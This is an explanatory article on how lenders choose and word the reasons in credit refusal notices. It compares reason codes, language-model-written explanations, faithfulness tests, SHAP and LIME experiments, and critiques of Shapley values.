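An accurate phrase can still give the applicant little information. "Poor credit history" might refer to late payments, heavy borrowing or a short record, so a person with a long credit report would not know which entries to check for mistakes. FinRegLab warns that bank examiners may object to a description this vague.

Inputs that combine several facts cause the same difficulty. "Unacceptable debt-to-income ratio" doesn't show whether the debts were too high or the income too low, and the two figures may come from different records that the applicant would have to correct in different places. In Pratama and Tseng's model, the loan grade, an internal rating, was the second most important input overall. A record of past default ranked sixteenth of 17 because the grade already reflected it. A notice based on the attributions would leave out past defaults even where they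 had led to a poor grade. As Pratama and Tseng observe, such a notice could be misleading about the decision even though it described the model accurately. The lender would have to explain the grade as well.

But a more detailed reason can mislead some applicants. FinRegLab's example is "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans", which is ideal for someone who has never missed a mortgage payment and needs to correct an error. Another applicant might respond by paying the mortgage first and falling behind on other loans, which would probably hurt the score about as much. Some lenders therefore prefer "recent delinquencies on credit accounts". This is reasonable if the model treats the different kinds of loan much alike, but if mortgage payments count for far more than the rest, the broader phrase hides the real reason.

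A lender that already has a list of approved phrases will also be tempted to pick the closest one, because a new phrase needs legal review and perhaps testing with customers, while an old one needs neither. The regulator's sample list is decades old, and FinRegLab describes it as short and very general. It may have no good phrase for newer inputs such as the flow of money through a bank account. A lender might then give a reason about income when the model's decision was based on overdrafts. Earnest's incomplete drop-down menu was a clear example of the same problem. The CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, an archived blog post, notes that the law doesn't prescribe any particular list, so a lender can add its own phrases.

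### Facebook's ad explanations

Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature, introduced in 2014, is an early example of explanations that were accurate but incomplete. *Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2018) criticized the company for showing only the two most innocuous criteria an advertiser had used, usually location and age, when more personal ones might also have applied. According to the summary in *Targeted and Troublesome* (2023), Andreou and colleagues found in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018) that the explanations were often incomplete or misleading.

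If an advertiser targeted people over 30 in Ohio who were interested in debt relief, an explanation that mentioned only age and location would be true, but it would omit the criterion the ad's recipient would most want to know about. A credit notice would have the same fault if the lender chose its four reasons because they were inoffensive, regardless of how much each affected the decision.

Facebook has since expanded the feature. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) describes a section on the advertiser's choices, which covers interests, profile information, location and "custom audiences" (groups of specific people the advertiser wants to reach). In 2023 Facebook added a section called "Your activity", which lists the user's actions that influenced the ad's delivery.

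The new section is harder to check than the advertiser's choices. An auditor with access to the record of what the advertiser entered can compare it with the choices shown in the explanation. The list of activities comes from machine learning models that resemble the ones involved in delivering ads, so its accuracy is limited by how similar the models are.

### Letting a language model write the explanation

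Some researchers have proposed replacing stock phrases with a paragraph that a language model writes for each applicant. A program calculates the attributions as before, then passes them to the language model along with the applicant's details. The language model is explaining another model's decision, whereas in a rationale it explains its own answer.

A correctly filled template can't misreport the numbers it receives, because the program looks up each phrase by a fixed rule. If the lender assigns an input to the wrong phrase, every affected notice contains the same error, but a reviewer can find it by reading the few dozen entries in the lookup table. A language model writes new text for each applicant, so someone has to check every notice.

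Language models are very good at plain copying. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a ranking of inputs for 500 borrowers under each of two credit models and asked for the same ranking back as a list. The 3,000 lists contained one error, where "2 Years" became "2 Months". When the researchers withheld the ranking and asked for the four most important inputs, only 6% to 23% of the answers matched, depending on the models. Random guessing among the 24 inputs would have matched 17%. Showing the language models two worked examples helped, but the best average was only about 52%.

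These lists didn't state whether an input had helped or hurt the applicant. Many of the errors in prose explanations are about this direction. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain adverse decisions about loans, jobs and education. Each prompt contained the three largest attributions and their signs. For 100 refused applicants in a set of German loan records, the researchers checked whether the prose correctly stated the applicant's figures (value), the direction of each input's effect (sign) and the inputs' order of importance (rank).

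| Language model | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |

The two most expensive models made the fewest errors. Stronger models than those tested were available when the study appeared in November 2026, and they would probably make even fewer. But a lender that wants cheap explanations, or wants to keep applicants' data on its own computers, may well choose a small model.

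Across all four datasets, 86% of the sign errors presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the adverse decision. In the German loan data, having no checking account lowered the estimated risk, but GPT-4o mini always described it as a drawback. That explanation was plausible because it fit common sense about credit, but it was unfaithful to the credit model. An applicant who believed it might open an account and, if the model stayed the same, become less likely to get a loan.

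Some of the errors were invented problems. For a third of the students in one dataset, the three largest attributions all counted in favour of passing, although the model had flagged these students as at risk of failing. Two of the language models then made up a problem, for instance by mentioning past "challenges" to students who had never failed a class. A program that fills templates can avoid this by skipping favourable inputs and using the first unfavourable one on the list.

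The errors also affected women more than men. GPT-4o mini tended to name the checking account as the main reason for a loan refusal regardless of the attributions, but the account was the main reason for 57% of the men and only 38% of the women. As a result, its explanations gave the correct main reason for 90% of men and 65% of women, even though sex was not an input to the credit model.

Even when few individual statements are wrong, many explanations can contain an error. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 explanations by a DeepSeek model, each covering four inputs. The explanations gave 99% of the values, 95.8% of the signs and 90% of the ranks correctly, yet 31 of the 100 contained at least one error. The researchers chose this run, the worst of four, to leave room for improvement. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component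 Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which presents a tool that explains how language models work, reports that automatic checks confirmed 87% to 92% of the statements a Qwen model wrote about attributions.

He and Martens then added a checking step. One language model extracted the claims from each explanation, a simple program compared them with the attributions, and the writing model revised anything that didn't match. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of faulty explanations fell from 30 to 3 within three rounds. But when they added a reviewer model to improve the flow, 28 faulty explanations remained. The reviewer sometimes suggested grouping similar topics, which broke the order of importance, or reversing an effect that seemed to defy common sense.

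Pratama and Tseng describe an applicant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model put the probability of default at 94%, mainly because of the size of the loan. Microsoft's phi-2, a small language model, attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and purpose for borrowing, all of which had lowered the estimate, and didn't mention the size of the loan. One case with a small, old model can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a language model can give the wrong reasons even when its prompt contains the right numbers.

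They recommend checking every text automatically before it goes out. Every factor in the text should also be in the prompt, its direction should match the attribution, and the largest factor should appear. If a text fails, the lender should send a fixed template instead. The comparison takes little computation, but a program first has to extract the factors and their directions from the text. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a language model for this, and six of the 100 readings they checked by hand contained a mistake.

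Upstart's 2024 post describes a use of language models that avoids most of this checking. The language model drafts one message for each group of inputs, and an employee edits it before the company adds it to its stock messages. Employees therefore review only one text per group, however many people apply.

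## Do the stated reasons pass tests of faithfulness?

A lender can check a reason code against its lookup table, but it has no list of true reasons to check an attribution against. A credit model is a formula or a collection of decision trees, and it contains no record of why it refused a particular person. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes this lack of known correct answers as a main challenge in comparing tests of faithfulness.

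Simulated data only partly solves the problem. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* uses data simulated from a known risk formula, which made it possible to calculate that late payments (2.01) and revolving credit (1.05) were both real evidence of future default for a refused applicant with a seriously overdue account. But these values describe who defaults, and a faithful explanation has to match the trained credit model, which can rely on other things.

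Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by changing some of the model's inputs and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that such tests normally replace some inputs with values from a baseline case, and that the choice of baseline significantly affects the result. So a test of a credit explanation needs a reference profile, just as the explanation does.

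### Infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Shanklin and colleagues compare three established tests. In the formulas below, *s*(*x*) is the model's score for case *x*, and a higher score supports the decision more strongly. For a credit refusal, *s*(*x*) is the risk score.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats an attribution as a forecast of how the score will respond when the inputs change:

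$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here *I* is a change that the tester makes to the inputs, and φ is the attribution. Their product is the fall in score that the attribution predicts, and the square brackets hold the actual fall. The tester squares the difference and averages it over many changes, so a lower figure is better.

DeYoung and colleagues proposed comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2020 for explanations that pick out words in a text. Both start from the set *R* of inputs that the explanation names:

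$$\text{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})\qquad\qquad \text{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls when the tester removes the inputs named in the explanation. A large fall is good because it means the decision depended on those inputs. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the tester keeps only the named inputs. Here a small fall is good because it means those inputs are enough to support the decision by themselves. In a text, removing an input means deleting a word. In a credit application, it could mean replacing the input's value with the one in the reference profile.

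Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which the three tests disagree. In credit terms, an applicant has four problems, A to D, and a risk score of 20. An applicant with none of them scores 0. The score for each relevant mixture is as follows:

| Problems present | Risk score |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 20 |
| B, C, D | 8 |
| A, C, D | 17 |
| A, B, D | 18 |
| A, B, C | 19 |
| A, B | 1 |
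| B, C | 7 |
| C, D | 6 |
| A, D | 5 |

Three rival explanations assign different numbers to the four problems, and each lists the two problems with the largest numbers as the reasons. The tester measures infidelity by fixing one problem at a time.

| Attribution to A, B, C, D | Reasons named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
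| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation does best on each test. Fixing A alone lowers the score by 12, fixing B alone lowers it by 3, and so on, so the explanation that names A and B exactly predicts the effect of fixing any one factor. It is also the worst of the three on sufficiency, because A raises the score mostly in combination with C and D. An applicant with only A and B would score 1. C and D are the best pair on comprehensiveness because removing them leaves only A and B, which lowers the score to 1.

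The example is artificial and proves only that such conflicts can happen. They depend on interactions, so on a points scorecard, which has none, the exact contributions would perform best on all three tests.

### Different claims or unreliable tests?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are to be expected, because an explanation doesn't specify what it claims. A notice that lists "short credit history" might mean that the refusal depended on the short history, that the short history was enough to cause a refusal, or that it accounts for a large share of the score. Shanklin and colleagues call faithfulness an incompletely specified requirement because it requires the claim to be accurate but leaves open what the claim is.

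According to Shanklin and colleagues, a test must specify what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. The infidelity test treats the attribution as a numerical forecast, compares the case with many altered versions of it, and averages the squared errors. The comprehensiveness test treats the named inputs as ones the decision depended on and makes a single comparison. The researchers rewrite eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They conclude that the tests measure different quantities, so a better measuring procedure wouldn't make them agree.

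They also apply the idea to the Wells Fargo method, which chooses reasons by baseline Shapley value. They show that this method always picks the notice that would do best on one particular test. In that test, the lender switches various groups of factors to the reference profile's values and calculates how closely the fall in score tracks the share of the notice's reasons that it switched. If a lender using the method adopted this test, every notice would get the highest possible mark for its length. That result would not be independent evidence, because the method and the test rely on the same choices about interactions and the reference profile.

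Other researchers see the disagreement as a sign that the tests don't work. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), who concluded that some of the tests "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Azzolin and colleagues (2025), who doubted that faithfulness was a sensible design goal for graph neural networks, which process networks of linked items.

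*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, describes a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that came first on one test often came last on another. Some tests also depended strongly on settings whose effects their inventors had not documented. The review recommends running several different tests and reporting where they disagree. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) adds that tests with similar mechanics tend to rank methods similarly, so agreement among three tests that all change pixels step by step would be weak evidence that the ranking is right.

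The two views are compatible. The example with A to D involves no measurement error, so at least some disagreement comes from testing different claims. But if the result of testing one fixed claim changes when the tester changes an undocumented setting, the test is unreliable, and clarifying the claim won't fix it. Removing inputs can also produce cases unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's response to them may be weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

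*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan et al., 2022) compares tests by their "diagnosticity", the probability that a test prefers the more faithful of two explanations. Since nobody knows how faithful a real explanation is, the study used randomly generated ones as the unfaithful member of each pair. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* reports that comprehensiveness and sufficiency did better than the other tests. But lenders rarely choose the reasons in credit notices at random. A more realistic error is to list the fifth most important reason in place of the second, and a test that detects random explanations may well miss it.

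### A test on 3,000 refusals

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that FinRegLab ran with researchers at Stanford. The researchers trained several credit models on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The simplest was a logistic regression with few inputs, and the complex ones used hundreds. The researchers treated anyone with a predicted default probability above 10% as refused, and drew a random sample of 3,000 credit card applicants whom one of the complex models would have refused.

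Five software companies then named four "drivers" of each refusal, meaning the inputs most responsible for it. The researchers added four sets from open-source tools, making nine in all. Six of the nine tools used SHAP, a software package that estimates Shapley values. Four of these picked the inputs with the largest positive values, meaning those that raised the applicant's risk most. The other two ranked inputs by absolute size, so they could also pick inputs that had lowered the risk. The remaining three tools used LIME, which fits a simple model, usually linear, to the credit model's outputs for cases similar to the applicant and uses the simple model's weights as the attribution.

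The researchers ran two tests. In the nearest-neighbour test, they found the other applicant with the closest values on the four drivers and checked whether the model would refuse that person too, as it should if those drivers explained the refusal. In the perturbation test, they improved the four drivers and recalculated the default probability. They moved each numerical input one standard deviation in the favourable direction, but never beyond the range in the data. They flipped yes-or-no inputs and switched categories at random. As a benchmark, they repeated both tests with four randomly chosen inputs.

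The averages for the complex models were as follows:

| How the tool chose the four drivers | Look-alikes accepted | Change in default probability after improvement | Applicants approved after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The tools that used positive SHAP values did far better than the rest on both tests. On the nearest-neighbour test, their results ranged from 3% to 6%, while those of the LIME tools ranged from 20% to 42%, so at least one LIME tool did worse than random choice. "Improving" the drivers that LIME picked often raised the predicted risk.

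The two SHAP tools that ranked by absolute size did much worse than the other four, with roughly a fifth of look-alikes accepted. This is probably because their lists included points in the applicant's favour, which an accepted look-alike would share. All six tools used the same kind of estimate, so a lender could lose most of the benefit of a good attribution just by ranking by absolute size.

On the logistic regression, positive SHAP values did better on one test and LIME on the other. In the nearest-neighbour test, 9% of look-alikes were accepted with positive SHAP values, compared with 18% for LIME and 27% for random choice. But improving the drivers identified by LIME won approval for 16% of applicants, compared with 9% for positive SHAP values. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME did better here because it relies on a local linear approximation, which suits this type of model.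 Each average covers only three or four tools with widely varying results, so the reversal is weak evidence about the methods. But it shows that tests can conflict on real credit data as well as in invented examples.

The nearest-neighbour test resembles sufficiency because it holds the named inputs fixed and lets the others vary, but here the others vary as they do among real people. Someone with the same late payments as a refused applicant will often have further problems, and the model may refuse that person because of those other problems. An input the model ignored could therefore pass the test if it was closely correlated with inputs the model used.

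The perturbation test can detect this, because changing an ignored input has no effect on the score. The researchers also compared each driver with the input most correlated with it. On the complex models, changing the drivers from all four positive-SHAP tools lowered the predicted risk more than changing their correlated substitutes did. For the LIME tools, this was true in only 56% of comparisons. LIME may have done poorly partly because it got the direction wrong. Each tool had to report which way to move its drivers, while the random and correlated benchmarks took their directions from SHAP, so a tool that identified the right input but the wrong direction would have failed.

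A list of reasons can pass the tests without being the only correct one. On the complex models, two positive-SHAP tools agreed on an average of only 1.8 of the four drivers for the same applicant. Much of this disagreement disappeared when the researchers merged inputs into broader categories such as credit utilisation. The disagreement would probably matter less on a notice that groups its reasons, but the two tools could still point an applicant to different entries to check.

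### Why the improvements won so few approvals

Even with the best tool, improving the four drivers won approval for only 15% of applicants on the complex models. The reasons given to the other 85% may have been just as accurate, because the improvements lowered the predicted default probability by an average of only 5 percentage points. That is enough to bring someone from 14% to 9%, below the cut-off, but it would leave someone at 40% far above it.

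Blattner and colleagues point out that many applicants were far from the cut-off and that four inputs out of hundreds can't be expected to move the prediction much. The size of the improvements was also somewhat arbitrary, since the researchers could have chosen two standard deviations instead of one. And because they changed inputs in isolation, they might lower an applicant's current card balance but leave the six-month average as high as before, when in real life the two would fall together.

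The figure also varies with the credit model. Some of the companies supplied their own models, and on one of these the improvements led to approval for 38% of applicants. The 15% reflects the models and the cut-off as much as the explanations, so it isn't a general measure of how faithful credit explanations are.

The figure shows that a correct list of four inputs can leave out most of what keeps an applicant from getting a loan. A lender can comply with the rule on principal reasons and still send a notice that would be inadequate as a plan for getting approved. In a separate task, the researchers asked companies to find a realistic way for each applicant to get approved within a year. For the complex models, the changes the companies suggested were often not enough unless they were numerous or impractically large.

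The companies didn't convert their drivers into reason codes, so the experiment tested inputs rather than printed reasons. Its results don't cover any errors from grouping the drivers or wording the reasons.

### Testing a whole reason at once

In its 2026 framework, FinRegLab proposes a revised perturbation test that comes closer to what applicants see. The lender takes a refused applicant and one reason from the notice, then picks one of its best applicants at random. It replaces every input under that reason with the best applicant's values and scores the application again. The risk should fall, and the reason should move down the list. The lender repeats this with several good applicants and records the average improvement with a confidence interval.

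FinRegLab illustrates the test with the applicant whose late card payments contributed 0.7. After the lender replaces all four late-payment counts with zeros, their contribution falls to 0, and the notice lists credit utilisation (0.23), unsecured balances (0.12) and recent bankruptcies (0.11) first. Changing related inputs together avoids lowering the card balance while its average stays high. Taking all the values from one real person also keeps them consistent with each other.

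This part of the test is easy to pass. Once an input equals the reference profile's value, its baseline Shapley value is zero by definition, so a reason can drop off the list even if it had little to do with the refusal. The fall in risk is better evidence, but switching to the best applicants' values would lower the risk for many factors, including minor ones.

FinRegLab's second check is more demanding. The lender also replaces the inputs under reasons left off the notice, and checks that this lowers the risk by less than replacing the inputs under the listed reasons does. This could reveal that the notice omitted something important. It would also expose the conflict over interactions, because replacing a factor that the Shapley ranking left off the notice could lower the risk more than replacing a listed one. The lender would then have to decide whether the notice or the test was wrong.

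FinRegLab acknowledges that its method "does not provide perfect ground truth", because high risk can show up in several related inputs even when the lender hasn't grouped them. The choice of replacements is also debatable. As with the reference profile, applicants who barely passed would probably suit a notice of refusal better than the best applicants would.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports what proportion of people refused by a credit model could get approval by changing only the top-ranked input, only the second-ranked input, and so on. This is a good test of whether an explanation helps applicants, but a poor test of faithfulness. A past bankruptcy may be the true reason for a refusal, but it would score zero because nobody can undo it.

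### Can exact Shapley values mislead?

The good results for SHAP in the 2023 experiment are for estimated Shapley values, which can contain errors. Some researchers also object to the exact values.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers people who use an attribution to predict how a model would respond to a small change to the current case, such as a small increase in income. Its theorem covers every attribution method that is "complete" and "linear", including Shapley values. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the score and the baseline. It is linear if, when the inputs don't interact, each input's attribution depends only on its own part of the formula.

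The difficulty arises even with a single input. Suppose that two models score risk from credit use alone:

| Credit use | Risk score, model 1 | Risk score, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| 90% (applicant) | 3 | 3 |

Credit use has a Shapley value of 2 in both models, because the score rises from 1 to 3 between the reference and the applicant. But if the applicant reduces credit use to 80%, the risk falls in model 1 and rises in model 2, and nobody could tell from the Shapley value which would happen.

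The theorem generalises this example. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether the model has a certain local behaviour, such as a score that rises with income. The decision rule's sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour when it is there, and its specificity is the probability of ruling it out when it isn't. Tossing a coin gives 50% for each. If the range of possible models is rich enough, then in the worst case

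$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1,$$

which is no better than tossing the coin. The proof shows that for any attribution and any local behaviour, a model exists that has both. The richness condition is easy for neural networks to meet, but linear models fall outside it, and their attributions do reveal how they respond to changes.

A worst case needn't be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications. They then tested how well attributions could predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in nearly every experiment. On tabular data, but not on images, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better.

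This seems to contradict the 2023 credit experiment, where SHAP did well and LIME badly, but the tasks were different. Bilodeau and colleagues moved an input by up to 10% of its range in each direction and asked about its effect. Blattner and colleagues asked for the four most harmful inputs out of hundreds and moved them by one standard deviation. An attribution could be good for identifying large problems but poor for predicting the effect of small changes.

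Shapley values divide the gap between the applicant and the reference, and in the example above the value of 2 is correct for both models. One could therefore reply that the theorem shows them failing at something they aren't meant to do. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it is less convincing as a defence of a credit notice, because many applicants will take the reasons as advice.

Nair and colleagues recommend restricting the model so that the risk score never falls as overdue accounts increase. This avoids part of the problem, because reducing overdue accounts then can't raise the score. But reducing them might not lower the score either, since the score could be flat around the applicant's current number of overdue accounts.

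*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also criticises the theorem, but as unsurprising, since nobody should expect the sum of a few numbers to describe a highly non-linear model. It presents its own impossibility result for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and a positive result for attributions to groups of inputs. That gives lenders another argument for attributing scores to whole reasons, as some already do.

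Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question the explanation should answer, then running the model to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether changing ten inputs by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. This assumes a limit on how fast the output can change. So many runs are needed because the test covers joint changes to all ten inputs. Under the same assumptions, their formula gives a sensitivity of about 92% for a single input after five runs, so checking ten inputs separately would take about 50 runs. Computing exact Shapley values for the ten inputs would take 1,024. For a narrow question, testing the model directly can take fewer runs and be more reliable than the attribution.

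### When one fact decides the result

Huang and Marques-Silva raise a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. They prove that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant input and non-zero for an irrelevant one, so the irrelevant input ranks higher.

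*Explainability is Not a Game* gives an example in which a college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 7 if they study arts and come from an urban household, 4 if they study arts and come from a non-urban household, and 0 if they study humanities or sciences. The student in question is an honours science student from an urban household, so the model predicts 1, and honours status alone guarantees that prediction.

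In this version of the method, *v*(*S*) is the average prediction over all possible students who share the student's values for the inputs in *S*. Working through the formula gives these Shapley values:

| Input | Needed to guarantee the prediction? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | Yes | 0 |
| Urban household | No | 1/12 |
| Studies sciences | No | −1/2 |

Honours status gets zero because its effects cancel out when averaged over all the orders in which the facts can be learned. The average prediction over all students is about 1.42, so learning first that the student is in the honours programme lowers it to 1. But the average for science students is 0.5, so learning the same fact after the field of study raises it to 1.

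Switching to a single reference profile doesn't remove the problem. If the reference is a non-honours arts student from a non-urban household, the baseline Shapley values are −1.5 for honours status, 1 for the urban household and −2.5 for the field of study. Honours status now has a nonzero value, but the field of study still ranks higher.

The nearest equivalent in lending is an automatic refusal for a past bankruptcy, where the lender must name the bankruptcy and doesn't need an attribution to identify it. In most scored refusals, no single input guarantees the result, but many inputs could belong to some set that does. Relevance is then little help in choosing which four reasons to list.

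The example was built to make a point, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that misleading values occur for arbitrarily many yes-or-no functions. The same issues arise in models whose numerical output changes smoothly.

The critics have since narrowed their objection. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that earlier work defined *v*(*S*) wrongly, but that Shapley's rule for dividing the total is sound. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a new definition, inspired by game theory, that it says eliminates all the reported flaws. A simple way to repair the college example is to set *v*(*S*) to 1 if the inputs in *S* guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. Honours status then receives the full value of 1, and the other two inputs receive nothing. Marques-Silva's July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, covered moving "From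 SHAP to nuSHAP", a corrected version of SHAP.

The repaired values would show which inputs secured the decision. They would no longer divide the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs, which is what lenders usually ask for. A lender would have to choose between the two meanings, and Shanklin and colleagues say every test of faithfulness requires that choice.

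*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a blog post for practitioners, objects to what it calls "explainability perfectionism". It accepts criticisms of SHAP and similar methods mainly as guidance for future research, and argues that people can keep relying on the methods while researchers perfect the definitions. This is hard for lenders to dispute, since the law requires them to give reasons now, but they still have to check whether a particular method works on their own model.

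### Faithful to a model that could have been different

Some disagreement between explanations comes from how lenders train their models. Two inputs, such as the current card balance and its six-month average, can carry almost the same information. A model may then rely on either one, and chance during training can determine which. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs overlap in this way, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to the model, stable when the lender retrains it, and complete, meaning that it ranks every input.

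The paper applies this to credit notices. If a lender trained the same kind of model twice on the same records, an applicant's main reason could change even though nothing about the applicant had. Each notice could still be faithful to its own model. According to the paper, SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values for each model, and the result applies to any attribution method that explains a single model. Grouping the two inputs under one reason would hide the switch, but little would be lost in this case because "high card balances" would be true either way.

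## Do fast or stored attributions name the same reasons as exact ones?

In the Stanford and FinRegLab experiment, two of the better tools often identified different drivers for the same refusal, although both estimated Shapley values. Two estimates can differ because neither program has run long enough. They can also differ because a shortcut calculates something other than the intended Shapley value, and then running the programs longer won't make the two lists match.

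### Sampling the orders

The Shapley value averages over every order of switching the inputs, and ten inputs have 3,628,800 possible orders. A program can estimate it from a random sample of those orders. It shuffles the inputs, switches them one at a time from the reference profile's values to the applicant's, and runs the model after each switch to record how much the score changed. It repeats this with new shuffles and averages the changes for each input. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) describes a version that draws separate samples for each input and runs the model twice per sample, once with the input switched and once without. The errors would cancel out over many repetitions, but any single estimate can be wrong.

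Suppose a short credit history adds 0.20 to an applicant's risk score and recent inquiries add 0.18. The effect of each factor depends on what has already switched, so it varies from one order to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a program samples *n* independent orders for each factor, the chance that it ranks them the wrong way round is approximately

$$P(\text{swap})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.20-0.18}{\sqrt{0.3^2/n+0.3^2/n}}\right)$$

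where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The denominator is the typical error in the estimated difference between the factors. With 100 orders each, it is 0.042, more than twice the true difference of 0.02.

| Orders sampled for each factor | Chance of a swap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 7% |
| 1,730 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 800,000 |

The third row uses Goldwasser and Hooker's sample-size formula for telling two inputs apart at the 5% significance level. The required number of orders rises with the inverse square of the difference, so factors only 0.01 apart would need about 6,900 each.

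Sampling doesn't always take fewer model runs than an exact calculation. Drawing 10,000 separate orders for each of ten inputs takes 200,000 runs, while calculating the exact values against one reference profile takes 1,024. A lender with hundreds of inputs can often avoid sampling too, by attributing the score to reasons rather than individual inputs. Twelve reasons would take 4,096 runs. The 23 phrases on the CFPB's form would take about 8.4 million, which is slow for a single letter but possible.

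Goldwasser and Hooker also tested how often real rankings are stable. They trained neural networks on five public datasets, chose 30 cases from each, and estimated the Shapley values of every case 50 times. On a set of 1,000 German loan records with 20 inputs, they couldn't confirm even the top-ranked input at the 5% level for more than a quarter of cases. When they allowed a 20% error rate, they could typically confirm the first two. An unconfirmed ranking may still be right, and two nearly equal inputs are enough to prevent confirmation. But a notice that gives four reasons needs more than the top two inputs to be ranked correctly.

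Their remedy is to concentrate computing time on features whose order is in doubt. In one census case, marital status led by such a wide margin that the first 100 samples settled its rank, so the program used the rest on features with closer scores. They also offer a test that checks only which features belong in the leading group, not their order. This suits credit notices, because the lender mainly has to separate the last reason it prints from the first one it leaves out.

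### Small errors near the cut-off

Researchers usually report how far estimates are from the exact values on average, which is a poor guide to whether a notice will be correct. Suppose a notice lists the four largest of an applicant's ten possible reasons, and the fourth and fifth largest contribute 0.11 and 0.10. An estimate that swaps these two values and gets the rest right has an average error of only 0.002, but the notice leaves out the true fourth reason. An estimate that overstates the largest reason by 0.10 and gets the rest right has five times the average error and 50 times the average squared error, but the notice still lists the correct four reasons.

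When an explanation swaps two nearly equal reasons, the applicant may lose a chance to find out that the lender's record of the omitted factor is wrong. Random errors can also give two identical applicants different reasons. A lender can prevent this by having the program use the same random numbers every time, but that makes the error repeatable without removing it.

Better sampling reduces the error without more model runs. In paired sampling, the program scores each mixture of applicant and reference together with the opposite mixture, in which every input takes the other profile's value. Jethani and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed 1,200–2,000 runs to match their explainer, and that pairing cut this to 250–1,000. Sampling each order of the inputs together with its reverse took 200–500.

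*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses earlier results to choose which pair to score next. After each run, the program looks for the pair that would most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Choosing takes time, so the method is worthwhile only when the model is slow. Given the same total time, it beat the best fixed sampling schemes when each model run took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs were enough. Most credit models are much faster than that, so a lender would probably do better to use the time for more samples.

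### KernelSHAP and LIME

KernelSHAP estimates all the Shapley values at once by regression. It scores a sample of mixtures and fits one number to each input, so that for each mixture the numbers for the switched inputs add up to about the change in score. The numbers for all the inputs must sum to the full gap in score between applicant and reference. In the opening example, switching A alone added 1, switching B alone added 2, and switching both added 5. No pair of numbers can match all three results. Among pairs that sum to 5, the closest fit is 2 for A and 3 for B, which are the exact Shapley values.

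For more than two inputs, the regression has to give some mixtures more weight than others. A mixture with *s* of the *d* inputs switched receives a weight proportional to

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

With ten inputs, a mixture with one input switched counts 70 times as much as a mixture with five switched. If the program scores every mixture, these weights produce the exact Shapley values. If it scores only a sample, the estimates approach those values as the sample grows. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) note that a popular software package uses 2,440 samples by default for 196 inputs. They needed a million samples to get values they treated as correct.

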